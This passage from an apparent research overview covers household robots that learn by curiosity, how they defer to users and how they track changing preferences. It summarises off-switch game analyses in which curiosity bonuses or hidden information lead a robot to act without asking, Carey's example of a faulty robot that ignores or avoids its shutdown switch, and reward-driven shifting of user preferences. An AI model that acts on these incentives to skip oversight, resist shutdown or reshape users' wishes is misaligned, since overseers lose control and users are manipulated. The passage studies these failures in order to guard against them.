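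A rule that makes the agent ask only when it is stuck is a poor safeguard, though. In the week when the household robot made nearly half its attempts on the cabinet, its absolute learning progress averaged 0.1375 over the four activities. With $\beta = 50$, it would have asked for help only about once in a thousand episodes, because it was making excellent progress. To protect the cabinet, the robot needs a reason to ask for permission even when it doesn't need help.

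### Why an uncertain robot gains by waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how such a reason could follow from the robot's uncertainty about what a person wants. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$ but the robot doesn't, and the robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of $U$, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

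Suppose the household robot is deciding whether to put a jumper through the washing machine. The wash has a 0.6 probability of being worth $+1$ to the user and a 0.4 probability of shrinking the jumper, which is worth $-2$. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$ on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the user permits the wash in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$ on average.

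In general, if the person permits exactly the actions with $U \geq 0$, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be either above or below zero. The robot benefits because the person's decision carries information about $U$. A random lightning strike carries no such information, so the robot would not have this reason to leave itself exposed to one.

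The gain disappears if the robot is certain about $U$. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, because it ignores what it has learned about its user. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for autotelic agents because they always have many possible actions.

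### What curiosity does to the argument

The robot in the off-switch game cares only about the person's payoff. An autotelic agent also earns intrinsic reward, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model leaves out. The simplest way to extend the model is to give the robot a bonus $c$ whenever the action goes ahead, for what it expects to learn. If the person stops the action, the robot learns nothing and gets no bonus. The two options are then worth

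$$\text{act: } \mathbb{E}[U] + c \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } P(U \geq 0)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \geq 0] + c\big)$$

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of waiting leaves only the cases that the person would forbid:

$$P(U < 0)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U < 0] - c\big)$$

The robot therefore waits only while the average harm in the forbidden cases is greater than $c$. For the jumper, that harm is 2.

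| Curiosity bonus $c$ | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The robot still asks with a curiosity bonus of 0.5, but with a bonus of 2.5 it washes the jumper without asking, even though it assigns a 40% chance to its user objecting. A large enough reward for finishing an assigned task would have the same effect.

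If asking carries no penalty, the *probability* of harm does not affect the threshold at which the robot switches from waiting to acting. If the risk to the jumper were 1% instead of 40%, the threshold would still be 2. But for a bonus of 0.5, the gain from waiting would be only 0.015, and any larger penalty for asking would make the robot act. There usually is some penalty, since asking takes the user's time. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier proof by Freedman and Gleave that the main results of the original game depend on human feedback carrying no penalty.

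The curiosity bonus for opening the cabinet would also likely be largest at the worst time, while the robot was still learning to open it and might know little about what could go wrong. Once the robot had mastered the cabinet, the bonus would vanish and the robot would again gain by asking, but by then it would have opened the door many times.

A designer could give the robot the bonus even if the user says no. The bonus would then cancel out when the robot compares waiting with acting, so the robot would always prefer to wait. But it would also receive $c$ for every refusal, so it could collect reward by repeatedly asking to open the cabinet. It would be better to use curiosity only to choose what the robot proposes, not to decide whether it waits. This ranks permission above learning and restores the original result for any size of bonus.

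All of this assumes an agent that calculates expected values correctly for a single decision. An agent that learns by trial and error might fail to ask even when the bonus is small, because it has never learned that asking is worthwhile.

### People make mistakes

The argument for waiting also assumes that the person always decides correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax this by supposing that the person permits an action with probability

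$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ now measures how erratic the person is. Such a person rarely gets important decisions wrong but is close to tossing a coin on trivial ones. With $\beta = 1$, the user would permit the wash 73% of the time when it is a good idea and 12% of the time when it would shrink the jumper. Without any curiosity bonus, waiting is then worth 0.34, less than before but still more than acting or switching off. With $\beta = 10$, the user would allow the harmful wash 45% of the time, waiting would be worth about −0.05, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

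If the robot expects the action to be good on average and the person is unreliable, it has a reason to go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends this to a robot that receives a series of orders. A blindly obedient robot carries out each one. Another kind of robot uses the orders as evidence of what the person wants and does whatever seems best by that standard. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, the second robot can do better on average, provided that its model of the person is right, but only by disobeying some orders. As it learns more about the person, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best.

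The proviso about the model is the weak point. Suppose a robot assumes that its user sorts clothes by fabric and colour, when the user sorts them by owner. Many of the user's orders will look like mistakes, and the robot will disobey them. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to at first, but still ended up doing as well as possible.

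Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few, and suggest a test for missing ones. The robot obeys its first ten or so orders whatever they are. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the person. A robot with a good model would nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this removed much of the harm from missing features and did no harm when the model was right. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

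### When the robot is wrong about what people value

A more serious objection is that the robot's uncertainty protects people only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programmer's slip removes the incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to serve a person whose values it has to infer.)

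Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so the payoff is $-50$, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the average payoff is negative however well the person gives orders.

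An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, but carrying on is the best action under both values it considers possible, so an order to stop gives it no reason to stop.

Carey then tries several fixes. If the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't, for an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robot shut down too, which leaves the person with nothing. A more careful scheme gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. That works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit. A curious robot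 might get that benefit from the novelty of trying a new way round the switch.

The test that Milli and colleagues proposed would not catch every error of this kind either. Carey describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart. The household robot, for example, might record both a cool wash and a hot wash as "wash". If its user orders a cool wash every time, the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test. It could then run a hot wash when it begins to act on its own judgement.

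Carey's preferred solution is a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the robot's software contains serious mistakes. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not build one.

Later work states the conditions for safe deference more exactly, but they are demanding. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if it knows the person's values, it is able to shut itself down, the person never asks for a shutdown that would make things worse, and the agent knows everything the person has observed. A household robot would rarely meet the first condition, and it would fail the last if its user had read a washing label it hadn't seen.

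### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

A robot may also know things that its user does not. Garber and colleagues show that, in this case, even an ideal assistant serving a person who reasons perfectly should sometimes act without asking. In their example, an assistant has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

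| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running the version 1.0 code at once, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asking only about the code that might crash the computer.

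Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often under the best joint policy. This problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it knows. If it says which version the code is for, the user can make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Similarly, a household robot that asks "May I wash this?" is less useful than one that adds "The label has faded and I can't tell whether it's wool."

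A bare question can still be informative if the robot asks only when it has reason to worry. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyzes this for a warehouse robot that plans to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors detect a broken bracket, so it knows the average payoff will be −840 instead of the usual +430. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. By that estimate, the plan's expected payoff is $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$, so the operator would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot proceeds without asking and the load falls.

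The accident happens because the operator reads nothing in particular into the robot's question, even though nobody is careless or has the wrong aims. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would treat the question as a warning and stop the robot. Tong shows that repeated experience can partly create this understanding, as the operator learns what tends to follow a question. A household robot that asked about every sock would teach its user that its questions don't signal hazards, and the user might say yes without thinking when it asked about the cabinet.

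Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an agent chooses between acting and asking while a person chooses between trusting the agent and checking it. The person's check takes effect only if the agent has asked. Safety therefore depends on the agent choosing to ask, and a strong enough curiosity bonus could give it a reason not to.

### When a robot should refuse

Sometimes a robot should refuse an order outright. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the examples of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it isn't safe, and a nurse robot whose patient asks for a glass of water while someone nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. It also proposes a chain of command that lets the user override the robot's objection. This suits a robot taxi that won't drive off-road because it could be damaged better than the nurse robot, since a thirsty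 patient shouldn't be able to call it away from someone who may be in cardiac arrest.

In all these cases the robot refuses for the sake of safety, the law or somebody's welfare. None of them would justify a robot refusing to fetch a cup because it was learning a lot about folding paper. A designer could enforce this distinction by requiring the robot to give a reason for any refusal and by rejecting its own learning as a valid reason.

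## How can an agent follow priorities that change?

A user who answers honestly may still answer the same question differently next month. Suppose the household robot's user once praised its stacks of cups but now complains about them, although the robot did nothing to cause the change. Such a change has four common explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Source of the change | Example | Are the old ratings still right? | Response |
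|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Stacking cups is welcome by day but too noisy at night | Yes, for daytime | Store the context with each rating |
| Change of mind | The user wanted laundry sorted by fabric and now wants it sorted by colour | No | Replace them |
| A person still learning what they like | The user tries several ways of folding towels before settling on one | Partly | Help the user compare, and expect early choices to be unreliable |
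| Change of user | Someone else in the home has started giving the ratings | Yes, for the first person | Keep a record for each person |

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, treats a preference as a state indexed by user, context, attribute and time. A robot that stores only the attribute, such as "stacking cups: good", and averages over the other three can't tell whether preferences differ between users, differ between contexts or have changed over time. *EvoArena* (2026), which tests language-model agents on generated histories of changing preferences, includes some that expire, such as a request for no laundry until Friday.

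### Context belongs in the description

Suppose the user rates ten stacks of cups at +1 every day and ten at −1 every night. The robot keeps a running average in which each new rating multiplies the weight of the old ones by 0.9. Once this pattern settles, the average is +0.48 each evening, so the robot keeps stacking cups after dark. Four complaints make the average negative, and it takes four compliments the next morning to make it positive again. Slower forgetting doesn't help, because with a factor of 0.99 it takes five. The robot will repeat these mistakes every day, even though the user's wishes have never changed.

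Keeping two averages, one for day and one for night, solves the problem without discarding any data. The investment agent that Xu and colleagues built had a similar problem in one run, when memories of rising markets misled it in a falling one. A new rule that filtered memories by market conditions raised the agent's average reward from 0.19 to 0.38. This is a single case and involves no human preferences, but it shows that old data can mislead in one context and still be worth keeping for another.

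Keeping separate records for each context requires more data. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is night or whether children are present, make 1,024 possible contexts, and the user will never rate anything in most of them. In the 2024 version of the Purpose framework, Baldassarre and colleagues propose a method that needs less data, in which context changes the priorities between desires but not the utility function that ranks outcomes within each desire. With children or animals in the room, for example, the robot would give more priority to safety. If the robot has three desires with 20 rated outcomes each, a new context requires three new numbers instead of 60.

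The robot still has to recognise the context. In the 2024 version of the day-and-night thought experiment, it does this by grouping its experiences after eight trials. It finds that visiting the person is worthwhile by day but not at night, and that visiting the charger is worthwhile only when the battery is low. When the user later asks for daytime visits, the robot already has a category that fits the request.

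Priorities can't handle every change of context, because multiplying a utility by a positive number never turns a welcome outcome into an unwelcome one. The separate penalty for night visits in the thought experiment works because it makes the context part of the outcome. The context has to be part of the outcome for stacking cups at night too. Priorities also can't express a change of mind within one desire. If the user now wants laundry sorted by colour, raising or lowering the priority of laundry won't help, and the robot has to revise the utility function.

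Baldassarre and colleagues also suggest that priorities could depend on the robot's current chance of success. This is risky for an agent that is still learning. If the robot was bad at laundry, for example, laundry would lose priority and the robot would get less of the practice it needed.

### What forgetting costs

After a real change of mind, old ratings do mislead, and forgetting them is the usual remedy. Suppose a user has rated a goal +1 for a long time and then switches to −1. If each new rating multiplies the weight of the old ones by $\gamma$, the average after $n$ new ratings is

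$$\gamma^n - (1-\gamma^n) = 2\gamma^n - 1$$

which becomes negative once $\gamma^n$ falls below one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this takes 69 ratings, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it takes 7. A user who rates the laundry once a week would therefore wait 16 months in the first case and seven weeks in the second.

Faster forgetting makes the average noisier, because it rests on fewer ratings. If the ratings vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has a standard deviation of

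$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}}$$

or about $0.07\sigma$ for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $0.23\sigma$ for $\gamma = 0.9$, roughly three times as much. Suppose the user mildly likes an activity and rates it +1 60% of the time and −1 otherwise. The slow average has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time, but the fast one has the wrong sign nearly one time in five.

An explicit instruction should override the average rating because it states the user's wish directly, while ratings only let the robot infer it. If the user says "stop sorting by fabric" and the robot counts this as one more rating of −1, the average falls from 1 to 0.98 with slow forgetting or 0.80 with fast forgetting, and the robot keeps sorting by fabric. This matters most for prohibitions, because a user can rate the opening of the medicine cabinet only after the robot has opened it. If the robot had first learned that opening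 the cabinet was welcome and then had to learn the ban from ratings alone, it might open it 69 times before stopping.

Later ratings shouldn't gradually cancel the instruction either. If the ban sets the average to −1 and the robot keeps averaging with $\gamma = 0.9$, seven careless ratings of +1 are enough to cancel it. A ban should stay in force until the user withdraws it or it expires. The robot also needs to know how long an instruction applies, and it can ask the user whether "leave the cups" means for tonight or for good.

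Tests of language models provide some evidence of how much it helps to state a change in preference plainly. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. These users mention events in their lives but don't say how the events have changed their preferences. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct answers after becoming a chief executive. The researchers asked 25 models to pick the reply that suited the user's current preferences from five options. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, was right 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the outdated option more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. Giving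 them only the relevant conversations, without that sentence, did not help.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that five models got wrong without the full history. It is also debatable whether anyone could always infer the right answer, since some chief executives still enjoy Socratic discussion.

### A change of mind or a bad day?

Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to see how often real events change people's preferences. Participants named an experience they had planned, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated them before and after. In 17.5% of 470 cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An event such as a new job or a new baby is therefore a good reason for a robot to ask its user whether their preferences have changed, rather than assume they have.

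People also contradict themselves without any such event. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six cases in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more tradeoffs. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired, and a machine should follow their later answers only in the first case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

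A robot can detect a change faster than a running average would by updating the probability of a change after each rating. Suppose that a user who hasn't changed their mind gives the opposite of their usual rating one time in ten, that a user who has changed gives it nine times in ten, and that the probability of a change was 1% before the latest ratings. After one contrary rating, the probability is 8%. After two in a row it is 45%, and after three it is 88%. The second contrary rating is a good moment to ask the user whether their priorities have changed. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so it would overstate the probability of a change if the user gave all three ratings at the end of one exhausting day.

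Ratings can also change because the user learns more about the result. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that immediate feedback may be misleading when consequences take time to appear. A user might praise a quick wash, then discover two days later that a jumper has shrunk and give the wash a low rating. The user wants the same thing as before but now has better information.

### When the robot's skill is changing too

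An agent that is still learning has a further difficulty, because its competence can change at the same time as its user's preferences. In one of the weeks described earlier, the household robot's competence at laundry fell from 0.70 to 0.50. If the user rates a well-sorted basket +1 and a bad one −1, the average rating falls from 0.4 to 0. But the average would also fall to about 0 if the robot's competence had stayed at 0.70 and the user now rated a well-sorted basket only 0.43. The robot should practise laundry more in the first case and probably less in the second. If it mistakes its own decline for a change in the user's preferences, it will practise less, get worse, and receive still lower ratings that seem to confirm the mistake.

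People's standards change as well. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) gave all participants the same instructions, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Depending on the group, the dog behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly in its first two runs. In the last run, it always took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated its first step on that route +9.8 on average if it had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if fairly well, and −10.8 if perfectly.

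MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model human feedback as a measure of improvement:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from the learner's usual behaviour. Once the robot sorts every basket well, a well-sorted basket is no better than usual, so $A$ falls to zero and the praise stops. A robot that used praise to set its priorities would then wrongly conclude that its user no longer cared about laundry.

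The robot can start by checking its records. If baskets that pass its test of success still get good ratings, its performance has probably declined. If they don't, the robot can use two queries to distinguish the remaining possibilities.

| Query | Performance has slipped | Standards have risen | The wish has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a recording of an imperfect attempt that the user once approved | Approval | Disapproval | Disapproval |
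| Show a picture of a perfectly sorted basket | Approval | Approval | Disapproval |

Both queries hold the robot's present skill constant, which an ordinary rating does not. They follow from the definitions of competence and preference, but no experiment has tested them yet. A tired user could still answer either one carelessly, so the robot should also ask for a reason before it drops a goal.

### Helping someone who is still learning

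A user who has just moved in may not know how they want their towels folded until they have tried a few ways. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this as a bandit problem with two players. In each round:

1. The person suggests an option, based on how much they enjoyed earlier ones.
2. The robot carries out that option or a different one.
3. The person sees which option the robot chose and experiences the reward. The robot never sees the reward and has to infer it from the person's later suggestions.

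Helping is easy if the person already knows what they like and only makes random slips. The robot can carry out whichever option the person has suggested most often. If $f_i$ is the probability that the person suggests option $i$, $\mu_i$ is its average reward, and a star marks the best option, then the robot's total expected regret, however long it runs, is at most

$$\sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu_* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$$

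If two options have rewards that differ by 0.5, and a person suggests the better one 80% of the time, the bound on regret is 2.5. An ordinary bandit algorithm that has to learn from rewards can't keep its regret below a fixed limit.

The same rule can fail permanently when the user is still learning which option is better. Suppose the user tries rolling towels, gets an untidy result by bad luck, and goes back to folding them in thirds. The robot then always folds in thirds because that is the most frequent request, so the user never finds out that rolling was better. Chan and colleagues prove that the user and robot can settle on the worse option forever.

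They also prove that a different robot avoids this if the person most often suggests the option with the best average result so far. This robot never stops trying every option from time to time, though the rate falls towards zero, and otherwise carries out the person's most frequent suggestion. Its average regret per round then shrinks to zero.

People who learn well on their own aren't always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an option after a good result and switch to another at random after a bad one. Alone, a person who does this wastes a fixed share of rounds forever. But each suggestion reveals whether the last result was good, so the robot can reconstruct the rewards and choose as well as the best possible learner. More generally, if there are $N$ options and the robot may choose a wrong one with probability at most $f$, the person's suggestions must carry at least

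$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. For 16 options and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits.

Chan and colleagues tested trained robot helpers with simulated people. Each person had 50 rounds and four options that paid either 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robots' help changed the total reward.

| Simulated person's strategy | Robot knows how the person learns | Robot assumes the person already knows what they like |
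|---|---|---|
| Usually choose the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a good result, switch after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy rule based on upper confidence bounds | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal rule (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot did more harm than good in four cases out of five when it ignored that people learn. It can also do harm by assuming the wrong kind of learning, and nobody knows which strategies its actual user follows. All the people in this study were simulated, and their tastes were fixed from the start, though they had yet to discover them.

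This kind of help conflicts with deference, since the robot sometimes does something other than what the user asked for. That is harmless with towels, particularly if the robot asks "shall I try rolling them this time?", but it would be wrong to experiment with anything the user has forbidden. In a follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) give the robot access to the rewards and have it correct for the person's aversion to risk, which they treat as a bias. But a user who accepts slower washing to avoid a small chance of ruining a jumper may simply care a lot about the jumper.

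### What a robot can infer by watching

A robot may only be able to watch while its user learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) find that what the robot can infer about the user's preferences depends on how the user learns.

The first kind of learner is *no-regret*, meaning its average regret shrinks to zero. An observer can find good options for itself by copying the learner's last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, the observer's is at most $1 + f(T)$.

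The observer can't work out how much the learner likes the other options, however long it watches. Suppose the user always chooses laundry. This is perfect behaviour if laundry is worth 1 and everything else 0, but also if all the activities are worth the same. No algorithm can tell these cases apart, so in the worst case its total error about the rewards grows in proportion to $T$. Similarly, if the user never opens the medicine cabinet, a robot can't tell whether the user would be indifferent or horrified to see it open.

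The second kind of learner makes informative mistakes. A *Boltzmann-rational* learner chooses option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R(a)}$, where $\hat R(a)$ is the learner's current estimate of the reward and $\beta$ sets how consistently the learner picks the best. Better options are more likely, but worse ones still get chosen, and how often they do reveals how much worse they are. Once the estimates have settled, the observer can recover the difference between two rewards from their frequencies $p(a)$ and $p(b)$:

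$$R(a) - R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

If a user with $\beta = 1$ picks laundry 60% of the time, cups 30% and paper 10%, laundry is worth 0.69 more than cups, and cups are worth 1.10 more than paper. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that inferring values from choice frequencies works even though the early choices come from poor estimates. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so its average error also shrinks towards zero.

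The observer needs to know $\beta$, because doubling it halves every difference the observer infers. The learner must also be converging on fixed preferences. When a user is discovering a stable taste, it makes sense for the robot to keep all the data, since early mistakes become a shrinking share of it. The robot needs to forget old data if the user's taste keeps changing, but the two kinds of user may behave identically in the first few weeks.

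### Learning from comparisons that drift

Users often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to rate either one. In a *dueling bandit*, the learner picks two options in each round and learns only which one wins. The learner is usually compared with the option that beats each of the others more than half the time, but that option may change when the user's preferences do. *ANACONDA* (2022) therefore argues for comparing the learner with the best option at each moment, as in ordinary bandits with changing payoffs.

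Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, give an algorithm whose regret by this stricter measure grows as

$$\sqrt{\Upsilon K T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of options and $\Upsilon$ counts how often the preferences switch. This bound and their bound for gradual drift essentially match the best rates for ordinary bandits, so comparisons are no worse than scores in this respect. But the amount of feedback matters. With four options and two switches, the formula gives 0.03 per round after 10,000 comparisons and 0.28 after 100. The loss in a round can't exceed 0.5, so the second guarantee is almost empty, and few users will make even 100 comparisons of laundry baskets.

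A comparison can also change what happens next. If the robot tidies half the room one way and half another so the user can compare them, it has to carry on from a half-tidied room. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) shows that this can increase the main term of the regret by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For an eight-step episode, that factor is 2.

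Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they train models on comparisons that people made over months or years. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model to favour the answers people chose. The adapted version discounts old comparisons much as the running average discounts old ratings. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison from 50 periods ago has about 8% of the influence of a new one.

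Tests of this method used Llama 2, a 2023 model, and simulated changes in preferences. In one test, the preferences drifted from typical American answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. In other tests, the gap reached 20 percentage points when most preferences had flipped shortly before the end. Discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same.

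Simply adding the date to each prompt did not help much. One likely reason is that the test date never appeared in the training data, so the model had no examples for that date. An important difference between a date and a context such as night is that the date does not recur.

Following a drifting preference also takes more data. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove that the regret shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, so halving the regret takes 16 times as many comparisons. Methods that can assume fixed rewards typically need four times as many.

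*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) makes a similar case for discounting within a conversation, where a user's intentions can shift from one turn to the next. But discounting by age weakens all old feedback, however important. If a user banned the medicine cabinet 100 periods ago and has not mentioned it since, the ban has less than 1% of the influence of a new comparison. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, describes this as a problem of arbitration, in which developers must decide which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in certain contexts.

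### Being ready for the next priority

A robot that immediately learns what its user now wants may still be unable to do it. How well it adapts depends partly on how it has explored. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares two exploration strategies in theory. One explores whatever is both uncertain and relevant to the current goal, while the other explores whatever would teach the agent most about how its world works, regardless of the goal.

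With a single fixed goal, the goal-independent strategy has no advantage. If new goals arrive that don't depend on what the agent has experienced, one algorithm can handle them as well as it handles a single fixed goal. But if someone chooses goals based on the agent's experience, as a user does by asking for whatever the robot has neglected, the regret of the goal-specific strategy over $K$ episodes can grow as fast as $K/\log K$, so its average loss per episode hardly shrinks. The regret of the goal-independent strategy grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, though it can be larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt{S}$ in a world with $S$ distinct situations.

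Kandemir and Çelikok note that autotelic agents also choose goals from their own experience, so the result applies to them even without a user. The result concerns small worlds that an agent can describe with a finite table, and a home is far larger. But it gives the user a practical reason to let the robot spend some time on activities that nobody has asked for. If the household robot had practised only laundry and its user then took up origami, the robot could understand a request for help perfectly and still fail 95% of the time.

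## What if the agent changes the preferences it is meant to follow?

So far, the user's preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the robot. But a robot that shares a home with someone for months also affects what that person wants. If its training rewards it for satisfying the user, it can raise its score by serving the user's existing preferences better or by shifting those preferences toward what it already does well.

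Suppose the robot plans two weeks ahead and can spend each week doing laundry or stacking cups (the numbers here are invented). It succeeds at laundry half the time and at cups 90% of the time. The user values each success at 10 for laundry and 2 for cups. After a week of impressive towers, the user comes to enjoy them and care less about laundry, so the two values swap.

| Plan | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
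|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry in both weeks | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 |
| Cups in both weeks | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10.8 |

The robot scores higher by changing the user's preferences than by satisfying them. The cups plan is worth only 3.6 by the user's original values.

This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the robot having a concept of manipulation. Its learning algorithm compares total rewards, which depend partly on how the user reacts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe the same incentive in software that chooses what people see online. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a system trained to maximise long-term engagement gets more of it by moving users towards those tastes.

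### When the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. Their *dynamic reward* model also keeps track of the user's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the user judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The rule for what happens next becomes

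$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability that action $a_t$ takes the world from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and the user from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so an action can change both the world and the standard by which the user judges it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating $\theta$ as one more feature of the state and applying ordinary reinforcement learning leaves open which version of the user should judge each step. The choice matters whenever no single plan is best under every reward function the user could come to have, as in the laundry example, where the original user prefers the laundry plan by 10 to 3.6 and the changed user prefers the cups plan by 18 to 2.

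In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values inaction at 10 per step and exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values inaction at −100 and exposure at 100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his original state. Over three steps, the total value of the system's actions depends on whether they are scored by Bob's original preferences or by those he holds as a conspiracy theorist.

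| Whose judgement counts | Always expose | Never expose | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | 30 | Never expose |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Always expose |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 30 | Always expose |

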